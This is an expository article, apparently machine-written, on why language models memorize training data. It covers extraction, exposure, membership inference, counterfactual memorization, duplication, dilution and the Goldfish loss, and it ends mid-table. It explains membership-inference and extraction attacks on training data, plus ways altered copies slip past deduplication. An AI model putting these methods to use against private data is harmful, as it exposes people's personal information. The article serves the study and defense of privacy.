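# Why neural networks memorize training samples: duplicates, overfitting, rarity and order of presentation

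## What it means for a network to memorize a sample

A sample is one item of training data, such as a passage of text or an image. A neural network memorizes a sample when it retains information about that particular item. The purpose of training, by contrast, is to learn patterns that many samples share. The clearest sign of memorization is copying. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the single sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. Given the opening words and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number.

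Larger models do this with longer texts. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on the novel *The Da Vinci Code* and found evidence of memorization for 68.5% of the book. This matters to copyright holders and to people whose private details end up in training data, and litigants now cite this research in court. Yet models do not reproduce most of their training text. When the same researchers gave another model, OLMo 2 32B, the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training data, it reproduced the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) in only 0.74% of cases. Researchers disagree about why models memorize some samples and not others, partly because they measure different things and call them all memorization.

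### How training works

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss on a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one in ten gives a loss of 2.3 (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms). The loss on a sample is the average over its tokens. Image classifiers use the same formula with the correct label in place of the next token.

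Training starts from random weights and proceeds in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of samples, works out the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would raise the batch's average loss fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the batch's average loss

The factor η is the learning rate. It usually rises over the first steps and then shrinks towards the end, so early and late samples do not change the weights by the same amount. The update rule does not favour general patterns. A gradient step lowers the loss on the current batch, and the resulting change in the weights may help the network predict all English prose or only one person's phone number.

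A full pass through the training data is called an epoch. Training for many epochs was common in 2018, but *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) describes a single epoch as standard practice for large language models. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. They also keep some samples out of training. The loss on these held-out samples measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on. Developers check one portion, the validation set, during training to decide when to stop, and use a separate test set once at the end.

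### Four measures

**Extractable memorization** is a precise version of the copying test. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) split a training sample into a prefix of k tokens and a continuation of 50 tokens, about 25 words. They gave the model the prefix and generated the rest by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. If the output matches the continuation token for token, the sample is extractable with k tokens of context. The share of samples that are extractable depends heavily on k. On a test set weighted towards much-copied text, a model with six billion weights completed 33% of the samples from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450.

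A model can sometimes continue a text correctly without having trained on it. The same researchers gave their prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset, and it completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the data the prompts came from. The GPT-2 completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. Cooper and colleagues made this kind of check part of the definition of memorization. They compared Wikipedia passages from OLMo's training period with matched passages written after it. With continuations of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate, calibrated on the later passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%.

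Their revised definition requires that the model give the continuation a probability that comparable non-training text never reaches (or reaches only rarely, at a chosen error rate), and that someone be able to obtain the continuation within a realistic number of queries. In *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the book meets the probability condition, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

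**Exposure** applies to canaries, artificial samples that researchers plant in the training data so that they can measure the memorization of them. Carlini and colleagues used the template "The random number is" followed by nine random digits, which allows a billion different canaries. They planted one, trained the model, and then ranked all billion candidates by the probability the model gave them. The definition is

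exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

A canary ranked first has an exposure of log₂(10⁹), about 30 bits, and one in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1 bit. In one example, the planted number, 281265017, ranked first. It was roughly fifteen times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

Because the canary is drawn at random, a high exposure needs no second model to confirm it. A randomly drawn number that was *not* in the training data reaches an exposure of 20 bits only about once in a million draws. But the measure works only where the full list of alternatives is known, and the model may not reproduce a canary even if it ranks first. In the same experiment, the most probable character after "The random number is" was 0, though the canary began with 2, so greedy decoding from that prompt would have missed it.

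**Membership inference** means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given sample was in its training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set it up as a game. A coin flip decides whether the guesser gets a training sample or a fresh one from the same source, and the guesser, who can query the model, has to say which. The obvious strategy, answering "training sample" whenever the loss is low, does badly because an easy image gets a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. On an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, the strategy was right 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should be most reliable.

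The remedy is to find out what loss to expect for each sample separately. The researchers trained many reference models (older papers call them shadow models) on random halves of a pool of data, so that every sample was in the training set of half the models. For each sample that gives two clusters of scores, one from models trained with it and one from models trained without it. They fitted a bell curve to each cluster and asked under which curve the score of the model under attack is more likely:

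likelihood ratio = p(score | trained with x) / p(score | trained without x)

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the sample was in the training set. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still treats this likelihood-ratio attack as the main benchmark for new methods. Carlini and colleagues argued that average accuracy is a poor way to grade such attacks. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone, but only the first is a danger. They therefore count how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging almost no non-members.

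**Counterfactual memorization** is how much better a model predicts a sample because that sample was in its training data. In the notation of Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, A is the training procedure, S a random subset of the data, and M the model's performance on a sample x:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

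The E stands for an average over many subsets and training runs. The researchers trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and defined M as the share of tokens the model predicted correctly. A news release written entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Notices about new stock options, which repeat the same paragraph with the company and prices changed, scored about 0.04.

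Counterfactual memorization resembles membership inference, and both can use the same set of models. But membership inference tests whether one finished model was trained on a given sample, while counterfactual memorization averages over many training runs. It therefore describes a sample and a training procedure, and an individual model may differ from the average.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRAP* that all four measures compare the probability a model gives to a text with some baseline. For exposure, the baseline is the list of rival candidates; for counterfactual memorization, it is a set of models trained without the sample. The researchers also warn that this similarity does not make the measures interchangeable.

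### A licence, a phone number and a counting sequence

Suppose a language model's training data include a common software licence copied into thousands of files, a private seven-digit phone number that appears on one web page, and a counting sequence ("1001, 1002, 1003" and so on) that appears in one document.

| | Extractable (greedy decoding) | Exposure | Membership inference | Counterfactual memorization |
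|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | Yes | Not defined | No signal | Near zero |
| Phone number | No | 17.9 of 23.3 bits | Yes, about 400 to 1 | 0.8 nats per digit |
| Counting sequence | Yes, misleadingly | Not defined | No signal | Near zero |

The model reproduces the licence word for word, so anyone would say that it has memorized the text. Yet the licence's counterfactual score is close to zero, because removing one copy leaves all the others. When each model is trained on a random quarter of the data, as in the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, 99.7% of the training sets meant to exclude a document with just 20 other copies still contain at least one of them. Membership inference also fails, because models trained without this particular copy behave like models trained with it. To see the effect, one would have to remove every copy at once.

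The phone number is the reverse case. Greedy decoding produces a different number, but suppose the true one ranks 40th among the ten million possibilities. Its exposure is then log₂(10⁷) − log₂(40), or 17.9 bits, and a number absent from the training data would rank that high by chance about four times in a million. Reference models trained without the web page can only guess, so their average loss is 2.3 nats per digit. Those trained with it average 1.5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the model under attack has a loss of 1.6, the likelihood ratio is e⁶, or about 400 to 1 in favour of membership. The counterfactual effect is the difference between the two averages, 0.8 nats per digit, which makes the full seven-digit number about 270 times as probable as it would be without the page.

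Even so, at 1.6 nats per digit an attacker would need about 220,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the number at least once. These figures are invented, but Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found the same gap between detection and extraction in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, where an attack correctly identified training samples that nobody could realistically extract. The score also depends on which tokens it includes. Seven digits would barely affect an average over a whole web page, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues score only the sensitive part of a document.

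The counting sequence passes only the copying test. A model trained without that document continues the sequence just as well, so membership inference and the counterfactual measure would find no difference. The matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues require would also exclude the sequence, because new counting sequences get equally high probabilities. It would still count the licence as memorized, because the licence is far easier for the model to continue than freshly written legal prose. Exposure does not apply to either text, because nobody drew them at random from a list.

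Whether a sample counts as memorized therefore depends on the measure. Extraction is the relevant measure for concerns about copying, while the others detect traces of individual samples that may never appear in the output.

### What counts as a cause

Here, a factor is a cause of memorization if changing it, with all else equal, changes how much a model memorizes. A cause is *necessary* if memorization never happens without it and *sufficient* if memorization always happens with it. A *contributing* cause raises the amount or chance of memorization, whether or not it is necessary or sufficient.

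A single clear counterexample can refute the claim that a condition is necessary for memorization, or the claim that it is sufficient. Refuting the claim that it contributes to memorization requires comparing amounts of memorization. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), for instance, calls overfitting a sufficient but not a necessary condition for memorization. Finding memorization without overfitting supports the "not necessary" part of that claim, but doesn't show whether overfitting increases memorization.

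Any claim about what causes memorization also has to specify how memorization is measured, because the same factor can raise one measure and lower another. Having more copies of a text in the training data makes it easier to extract from the model. But among the roughly 38,000 documents with near-duplicates (documents that differ from them only slightly) in one news dataset, Zhang and colleagues found a negative correlation (−0.39) between the number of near-duplicates and counterfactual memorization.

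It is hard to tell why a finished model memorized certain samples by looking for what they have in common, because the possible causes occur together. Text that occurs thousands of times tends to be boilerplate, which is predictable anyway, and a sample from late in training also arrived when the learning rate was low. A deeper problem, which Lesci and colleagues take from the statistics of causal inference, is that each sample either was or was not in a given model's training data, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. They address this by following a batch across checkpoints and subtracting the change in held-out samples over the same period. This assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel if the model had trained on neither.

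Experiments that intervene in training provide stronger evidence than methods that look for memorization afterward. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) argue that these methods can detect memorization but cannot separate its effects from those of architecture, data or optimization. They instead train families of otherwise identical models to memorize to different degrees. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) sorted excerpts from old books into 12 groups of 2,810 and presented each group a set number of times, from 1 to 128. They first balanced the groups by how predictable the excerpts were, so predictability cannot explain a difference between groups.

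Ustaomeroglu and colleagues wrote files on fictional job applicants and trained models to give each applicant's "portal number", which an unstated rule determined from six details in the file. They kept the files the same and varied only the difficulty of the rule. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few epochs and had memorized almost nothing at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models could lower the loss only by tying each number to a name, and memorization was higher at every such level of difficulty.

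Work of this kind is fairly new. *Position* (2026) presents memorization research as a model for the causal study of training, but still finds "very basic gaps" in what is known.

Researchers have proposed four main causes of memorization. The first is *repeated data*, meaning extra exact copies of a sample or of a long stretch of it, each of which adds another gradient step towards the same words. The second is *overfitting*, which means doing better on training data than on unseen data and is measured as the gap between the two losses. In a narrower sense, it is the stage of training at which the loss on unseen data starts to rise. The third is *rarity*, which means that few or no other samples carry the same information. According to the long-tail theory, which *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) summarizes, memorizing such samples can be necessary for good performance. The fourth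 is a sample's *place in the training order*. The traces of early samples may fade as training goes on (forgetting), leaving late samples with the stronger traces (a recency effect). *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the effect of order among the field's open questions. The four causes are hard to separate in practice. For example, adding a second epoch repeats every sample, tends to widen the gap between the two losses, and makes the last presentation of each sample more recent.

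## Exact duplicates in the training data

Text collected from the web contains many copies of the same passages. Models reproduce much-copied passages more often than others, and models trained without the extra copies reproduce less of their training data. Together, these findings support the conclusion that repeated data causes memorization.

Researchers can check the first three steps by counting. The fourth is an inference, and it fails if some other property of copied text explains the counts, such as boilerplate being easy to predict.

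### How much of the web is copied

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four English datasets for stretches of 50 tokens that occur more than once. They joined each dataset into one string and alphabetically sorted all its suffixes (the text from the first position to the end, from the second position to the end, and so on). Suffixes that start with the same words end up next to each other in the sorted list, so a single pass finds every repeat. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long.

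In C4, a cleaned collection of 360 million web pages, 7.18% of the tokens belonged to a repeated passage of at least 50 tokens. The figure was 19.4% for RealNews, a collection of news articles, and 2.76% for English Wikipedia. It was 0.76% for a benchmark made of single sentences, but most of those sentences are too short to contain 50 tokens.

These copies had survived earlier cleaning, which removed repeated paragraphs from C4 and, from RealNews, articles that opened with the same 100 characters. Filters like these miss an advertisement or quotation repeated across otherwise different pages. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations still occurred 61,036 times in C4.

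In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often each 400-character stretch of text occurred in C4 and in OpenWebText, a smaller web collection. Both contained millions of stretches that occurred ten times or more, and a few that occurred tens of thousands of times. Exact duplicates were therefore common, at least in datasets of that period.

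### How output rises with the number of copies

Kandpal and colleagues had models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights generate text without a prompt, and counted how often each 100-character stretch of the training data appeared. They compared the results with a hypothetical model that had memorized its data perfectly and only drew passages from it at random. That model would produce a passage with ten copies in the data ten times as often as a passage with one.

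The real models copied far less than the yardstick, especially where a passage had few copies, but their output rose much more steeply. A passage present 10 times came out about 1,000 times as often as a passage present once. If the rate follows a power law,

rate ∝ (number of copies)ᵃ

then 10ᵃ = 1,000 and the exponent a is 3. Doubling the copies would multiply the output by eight, and each of the ten copies would account for 100 times as much output as a lone copy does. The exponent comes from one averaged comparison, so it is a rough guide to the range between 1 and 10 copies and need not hold beyond it. But the rise was steeper than proportional for every model, passage length and sampling method that the researchers tried.

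In 2022, Carlini and colleagues instead prompted models with the start of a passage. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, on its training data, an 825-gigabyte collection of web pages, books and code called the Pile. Heavily duplicated text is so rare in the Pile that a random sample would contain very little of it, so they grouped sequences into narrow ranges of copy count, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 sequences of each tested length from each range.

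Between 2 and 900 copies, the extractable share rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so going from 9 copies to 90 added about as many percentage points as going from 90 to 900. Each further copy therefore added less than the one before, whereas Kandpal and colleagues found that each further copy added more.

### What one more copy does to the model

Both shapes can come from the same process. Each copy of a passage adds another gradient step towards the same continuation. These steps add up because they push the weights in much the same direction, whereas steps from unrelated samples push in different directions and partly cancel out.

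Each training step pushes up the right token's score, by a lot while the token is improbable and by almost nothing once it is nearly certain. A language model converts the scores of all possible tokens into probabilities, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the right token's score is p − 1, where p is that token's probability. A step therefore raises the score by an amount proportional to 1 − p.

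As a made-up example, suppose that every token in a 50-token continuation starts with a probability p of 0.05, and that each copy raises the token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 0.5 × (1 − p).

| Copies | Probability of each token | Does greedy decoding reproduce the passage? | Chance of sampling the passage word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.240 | Not necessarily | 1 in 10³¹ |
| 8 | 0.534 | Yes | 1 in 40 trillion |
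| 16 | 0.804 | Yes | 1 in 55,000 |
| 64 | 0.964 | Yes | 1 in 6 |

Greedy decoding always succeeds once every correct token has a probability above 0.5, because no other token can then be more probable. In the example, this happens at the eighth copy, and later copies cannot change the result. Random sampling must draw all 50 tokens correctly, and the probability of doing so is the product of their 50 probabilities. Between 8 and 16 copies, this probability grows by a factor of several hundred million.

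Carlini and colleagues used greedy decoding and counted each passage as either extractable or not. Passages need different numbers of copies to become extractable, because some are far more predictable than others. If these thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the share of extractable passages rises linearly with the logarithm of the copy count. Kandpal and colleagues counted how often a passage appeared under random sampling, and without a prompt the model also had to generate the opening words by chance. Small gains in each token's probability multiply across the passage, and at low copy counts the rate is far below its maximum.

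The example leaves out much of what happens in a real network, where tokens share weights and training on other text between two copies partly undoes the effect of the first. But it does show why we can't say how many copies memorization takes without specifying how we test for it.

### Model size and prompt length

How much a model memorizes also depends on its size. In the GPT-Neo family, Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the number of weights raised the extractable share of their test set by 19 percentage points, with an almost perfect log-linear fit. The GPT-2 models used for comparison showed no similar growth with size, so most of the increase in GPT-Neo was memorization rather than a general improvement in predicting text.

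The test set overrepresents heavily duplicated text, so the absolute memorization rates measured on it are high. On 1,000-token sequences drawn uniformly from the Pile, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced the last 50 tokens in 7% of cases, the smallest in 4%, and a large GPT-2 model in 2%. The researchers estimated from these comparisons that at least 1% of the Pile could be extracted from the largest GPT-Neo model but not from GPT-2.

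Longer prompts don't change the model, but they extract more of what it has memorized. The extractable share rose with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Many documents may share a passage's last ten words, but few share its last 400, so a long prompt singles out one continuation. A developer can make leaks rarer by limiting prompt length. The need for long prompts also makes auditing harder, because an auditor who doesn't already have the training text can't supply 400 words of it and will miss most of what the model has memorized.

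### Taking the copies out

These results show that duplication and memorization are correlated. To test whether removing duplicates affects memorization, Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on deduplicated versions, then had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. They counted a generated token as copied if it belonged to a 50-token stretch that appears word for word in the training data.

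After one epoch, the model trained on the original data copied 1.93% of its output tokens from the training data, compared with 0.14% for the model trained without the repeated stretches. After two epochs, the figures were 1.57% and 0.17%. Deduplication therefore reduced copying by a factor of about 14 after one epoch and about 9 after two. The deduplicated models predicted unseen text about as well as the original model, and sometimes better.

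Kandpal and colleagues compared the same two models using a different count. They generated a million texts from each and counted each distinct 400-character stretch of training data once, however often the model reproduced it. The original model reproduced 1,427,212 such stretches and the one trained on deduplicated data reproduced 68,090, which is 21 times fewer. Because repeats don't count, the drop cannot come merely from the second model repeating a few advertisements less often. The smaller dataset cannot explain it either, since the share of all training stretches reproduced fell by about the same factor, from 0.14% to 0.007%.

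Kandpal and colleagues also tried to identify the copied passages in the models' output with three membership inference scores. The best score compares the model's loss on a passage with the loss of a separate reference model. In the output of a smaller model trained on OpenWebText, it identified up to 60% of the passages with many copies in the training data but only 10% of those present once, at a setting that wrongly flagged one new passage in a thousand. In the comparison on C4, the deduplicated model copied far less than the original, but this score identified copied passages almost equally well in the output of both. The researchers suggest that the few passages a deduplicated model still reproduces are unusual in some way and therefore easier to identify.

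This is good evidence that removing duplicates reduces copying, but it does not quite isolate the effect of the number of copies. Deduplication changes the whole dataset and mostly removes certain kinds of text, such as templates, advertisements and licences. Carlini and colleagues had trouble separating the number of copies from the kind of text when they studied T5, a family of models that learn to fill in missing text. T5 memorized passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, and the difference was too large to be chance. The group with fewer copies consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

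They also prompted Lee and colleagues' models. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, exact deduplication cut the share that could be extracted from 3.6% to 1.2%. For sequences with more than about 100 copies, deduplication did not help, probably because the filter had missed slightly altered copies.

The developers of the OPT family of models trained it on a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile. Even the version with 66 billion weights memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. This result is even harder to interpret, because either deduplication or the other changes to the data could explain it.

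### Adding copies at random

The cleanest way to separate the effect of the number of copies from the effect of the kind of text is to assign the number of copies at random. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* with models of a realistic size. They trained eight models, one for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion weights), amount of training data (100 billion or 500 billion tokens) and version of the data (with or without added texts). The added texts included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and questions from standard tests of language models. They randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, though some of the smaller sets of texts used only some of these counts.

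Because copy counts were assigned at random, passages with 64 copies are on average inherently no more predictable than passages with none. To keep the counts accurate, the researchers also removed from the training data 7,540 documents that overlapped with the added texts. All the copies together made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, well below the level at which repeated data has harmed models in earlier work. A single training run contained thousands of these small experiments, which could have influenced each other, but three further models, each with only one category of added text, gave matching results.

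Memorization rose with the number of copies, and since chance alone had set that number, the copies caused the rise. How many it took depended on the text and on the test. These are the results for models trained on 100 billion tokens:

| Added text | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and everyday-reasoning questions | Accuracy of the answer | Higher after 1 copy on three test sets |
| Wikipedia passages | Lower loss than on passages left out | Detectable at 4 copies |
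| Wikipedia passages | Word-for-word continuation | Detectable at 16 copies |
| Biographies | Supplying a missing detail when the rest is known | Close to 100% at 16 copies |
| Chat logs | Matching a username to a description, from ten options | 34% at 64 copies |

The last four rows are for the larger model. The copy counts increased by factors of four, so "16" means somewhere between 5 and 16. The two Wikipedia rows are for the same passages in the same model, but one measures a trace in the loss and the other measures whether the model can reproduce the text.

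The test questions needed the fewest copies, perhaps because a correct answer requires only a small change in probability. If two answers are almost equally likely, one gradient step may make the correct one more likely, whereas a word-for-word continuation has to be right at every token.

Accuracy on the biographies depended heavily on what the questioner already knew, and was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. Results also differed between kinds of detail, such as occupations and email addresses, so a model may memorize one fact from a biography and not another. The chat result is the most indirect because the descriptions were never in the training data, so the model could link them to a username only through what that user had written.

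The larger model memorized more than the smaller one at every copy count, and it needed fewer copies to show a measurable effect. This experiment set copy counts at random, and its results confirm what Carlini and colleagues had found by observation.

### Why a larger corpus dilutes the effect

For nearly every kind of text, the models trained on 500 billion tokens needed more copies to reach the same level of memorization as those trained on 100 billion. In the 8-billion-weight model trained on the larger corpus, a membership inference test based on loss would correctly distinguish a book passage added once from one never added 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The figure rose to 56% for passages with 4 copies, 73% with 16 and 99.6% with 64.

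The number of gradient steps between copies may explain this. Each batch held 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so training took about 48,000 steps on 100 billion tokens and 238,000 on 500 billion. A text with 16 copies therefore appeared about once every 3,000 steps in the shorter run and once every 15,000 in the longer one. According to Wei and colleagues, an average batch contained 17 added texts in the shorter run and 3.4 in the longer one. The longer run had five times as many steps on other text between copies, and each of those steps can weaken the model's memorization of the repeated text. Wei and colleagues also found no measurable memorization at the end of training when the copies appeared only in the first quarter.

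The experiment does not show whether the wider spacing or the smaller share of the data matters more, because enlarging the corpus changes both. An older result suggests that the number of presentations is not the only factor. Kandpal and colleagues found that training for twice as many epochs made a model reproduce its training data about three times as often, whatever the copy count. Doubling the epochs doubles the presentations of every passage, just as doubling its copies would, yet the exponent of 3 predicts an eightfold increase for doubled copies. One difference is that extra epochs also repeat all the competing text, so the passage's share of the training data stays the same. The comparison is loose because Kandpal and colleagues did not assign their copy counts at random, and some of the steepness of their curve may come from much-copied text being easier to predict.

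A number of copies that is safe in one corpus may not be safe in another. Wei and colleagues recommend dilution in addition to deduplication. Dilution reduces the risk from copies that a filter has missed, but it requires a great deal of other text.

### 128 copies and no recall

Copies alone are not sufficient for memorization. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that a text can appear over a hundred times in the training data without leaving a clear trace. Apertus is a pair of open language models from Swiss research institutions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers inserted excerpts from old books into the training data between 1 and 128 times each. Afterwards they gave the models up to 5,000 tokens of an excerpt and compared the next 500 tokens of output with the original.

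They measured overlap as the length of the longest sequence of tokens that the two texts share in the same order, allowing for gaps, divided by the original's length. Unrelated texts score well above zero because common words line up by chance. With 500-token prompts, the larger model scored 0.178 on excerpts absent from the training data and 0.188 on excerpts with 128 copies. The longest unbroken shared run averaged six or seven tokens out of 500 for excerpts in the training data, compared with five for those left out.

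Under greedy decoding, the models often fell into repetitive loops, which could have hidden memorization. The developers therefore repeated the test with random sampling. The output was then about as varied as the originals, and the overlap stayed just as low.

The developers had changed the training objective. Apertus trained with a version of the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation:

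loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Gᵢ is 1 for most tokens and 0 for about one in 50, and |G| is the number of tokens with Gᵢ = 1. The model still uses a skipped token as context for predicting later ones, but it is never trained to produce that token at that point. When the model later generates the passage, it has to predict the skipped token from its general knowledge of the language. A wrong prediction changes the context for everything that follows.

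The Goldfish loss chooses which tokens to skip by applying a fixed formula, called a hash, to the preceding 50 tokens. The same 50 tokens always give the same result, so the loss skips the same tokens in every exact copy. If it skipped tokens at random in each copy, a token skipped in one would still count in nearly all the others, and 128 copies would provide about 125 gradient steps towards predicting it.

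When one token in 50 is skipped, a 500-token passage will almost always contain at least one skipped token, and about ten on average. A 50-token passage contains none 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), so the method should protect long passages better than short ones. The shared runs of six or seven tokens in Apertus are surprisingly short, because a model that had learned everything except the skipped tokens should often get much further before going wrong.

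Dilution probably explains part of the result. In the larger model, the first set of excerpts was spread over nine trillion tokens. If only density mattered, 128 copies in nine trillion tokens would be equivalent to about seven in Hubble's 500 billion, and one would expect little word-for-word recall at that level even with the ordinary loss. For a second set, spread over three trillion tokens, the equivalent would be about 21 copies. The main Apertus run was not repeated with the ordinary loss, so it cannot show how much of the result is due to the Goldfish loss.

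Hernández-Cano and colleagues made that comparison on a smaller scale. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on 83 billion tokens, once with the ordinary loss and once with the Goldfish loss. The excerpts were about a hundred times as dense in this data as in the first nine trillion tokens of the Apertus run. The Goldfish loss suppressed word-for-word recall at all three sizes, although in the largest model recall still rose slightly at the highest copy counts. Scores on standard tests stayed about the same, and the largest Goldfish model did better on most of them than the same-sized model trained with the ordinary loss.

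Copies are therefore not sufficient for memorization, at least in the sense of word-for-word recall. Carlini and colleagues found that, even with the ordinary loss, the largest GPT-Neo model failed to reproduce some passages with thousands of copies in the Pile, though many of its attempts differed from the original only in trivial characters. These results are still consistent with copies contributing to memorization. If copies work by adding gradient steps towards the same words, withholding a few of those steps from every copy should prevent word-for-word recall, and it did in the controlled comparison.

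The protection depends on the copies being exact. Of 10,672 planted excerpts, Apertus reproduced 22 at length, and all 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The web contains many versions of these works with different line breaks or spacing, and changing one of the preceding 50 tokens is enough to move the gaps.

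## Near-duplicates, templates and the difficulty of counting copies

Two editions of a psalm with different line breaks are the same text to a reader, but a program that compares them token by token may find no long match and count each as a text that occurs once. Under a looser matching rule, the same psalm might occur hundreds of times in the training data. So a claim that a model memorized a text with no duplicates depends on how one counts duplicates.

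### How deduplication programs recognize a copy

Exact-substring deduplication removes stretches of text, usually of 50 tokens or more, that occur word for word elsewhere in the dataset. It searches a sorted list of suffixes, as Lee and colleagues did to find repeats in C4, and can find a paragraph quoted in the middle of an otherwise new article. But a single changed token splits a match in two, and if both halves are shorter than the cut-off, they stay in the dataset. A lower cut-off would catch more repeats, but it would also remove ordinary phrases from the middle of documents.

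MinHash compares whole documents and tolerates small differences. It treats a document as the set of its n-grams, meaning all runs of n consecutive tokens, and estimates how far two such sets A and B overlap:

J = (n-grams in both A and B) / (n-grams in A or B)

This ratio is the Jaccard similarity, J. Computing it for every pair of documents would take too long, so the program first shrinks each document to a short fingerprint. A hash function gives every n-gram an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each document. Each n-gram in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two minima match only if that n-gram occurs in both documents. The probability that they match is therefore J.

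The program repeats this with, say, 200 hash functions and divides the minima into 20 bands of ten. It treats two documents as possible duplicates only if they agree on all ten minima in at least one band. For documents with similarity J, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − J¹⁰)²⁰, which is 90% when J is 0.8 and 2% when J is 0.5.

Both methods can miss the same pair of passages. Suppose two web pages of 1,000 tokens each contain a 100-token notice about a new stock option and otherwise have nothing in common. The notices follow one template, but the company, date, price and bid differ, and these four tokens are at positions 20, 40, 60 and 80. The longest run that the pages share is 20 tokens, so an exact filter with a cut-off of 50 removes neither notice. Each notice has 88 13-grams, of which 36 avoid all four changed tokens. Each page has 988, so J = 36/(988 + 988 − 36), or about 0.02, which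 is far too low for MinHash to match the pages. Even if each notice were a separate document, J would be only 0.26, although 96% of the tokens are the same.

If the notices were identical, the exact filter would remove the repeat, but MinHash would still miss it, because the similarity of the two pages would be only 0.05.

Someone who wants copies to survive can exploit this gap. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) were designing copyright traps, unusual sentences that a publisher hides in its web pages to find out later whether a model trained on them. They made ten copies of a 100-token trap and changed four evenly spaced tokens in each. The longest run shared by any two copies was then 41 tokens on average, below the usual cut-off.

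Training sets can also contain unplanned altered copies, even after deduplication. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) examined SlimPajama, a training set of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already halved the data by removing documents with a 13-gram similarity above 0.8. The researchers picked 100 sequences of 100 tokens that still occurred about 1,000 times each, and searched for versions that differed by a few token edits (insertions, deletions or replacements). On average, each sequence had about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. These included software licences with small differences in formatting and Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow one template.

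Exact-substring deduplication would not have solved the problem. The researchers estimated that about 2,500 versions of each sequence, all within 20 edits of it, would survive a 50-token filter. They scaled this figure up from a scan of 5% of the dataset. It is not typical of other passages, because they chose sequences that had many copies.

### What an altered copy counts for

Shilov and colleagues tested whether altered copies of a passage make a model memorize the original. They used 200 canaries, which were 100-token passages generated by another language model, and flipped a coin for each to decide whether to plant it in a collection of 100 public-domain books. Each planted canary appeared ten times, once in its original form and nine times with some tokens replaced. They then trained GPT-Neo 1.3B, an already pretrained model, on the books for one epoch.

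To measure memorization, they ran a membership inference attack on the original wording of each canary. They scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen planted canary above a randomly chosen one that was left out. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For comparison, they trained further models on one exact copy of each canary, on two, and so on up to ten, and looked up how many exact copies gave the same AUC as the altered ones:

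value of an altered copy = (equivalent number of exact copies − 1) / (10 − 1)

The formula subtracts 1 because the original is always present. In one run with ten tokens replaced, the attack did as well as it would have done with 6.36 exact copies, so each altered copy was worth 5.36/9, or 0.60 of an exact one. The averages over five runs were:

| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | AUC | Value of an altered copy |
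|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 |
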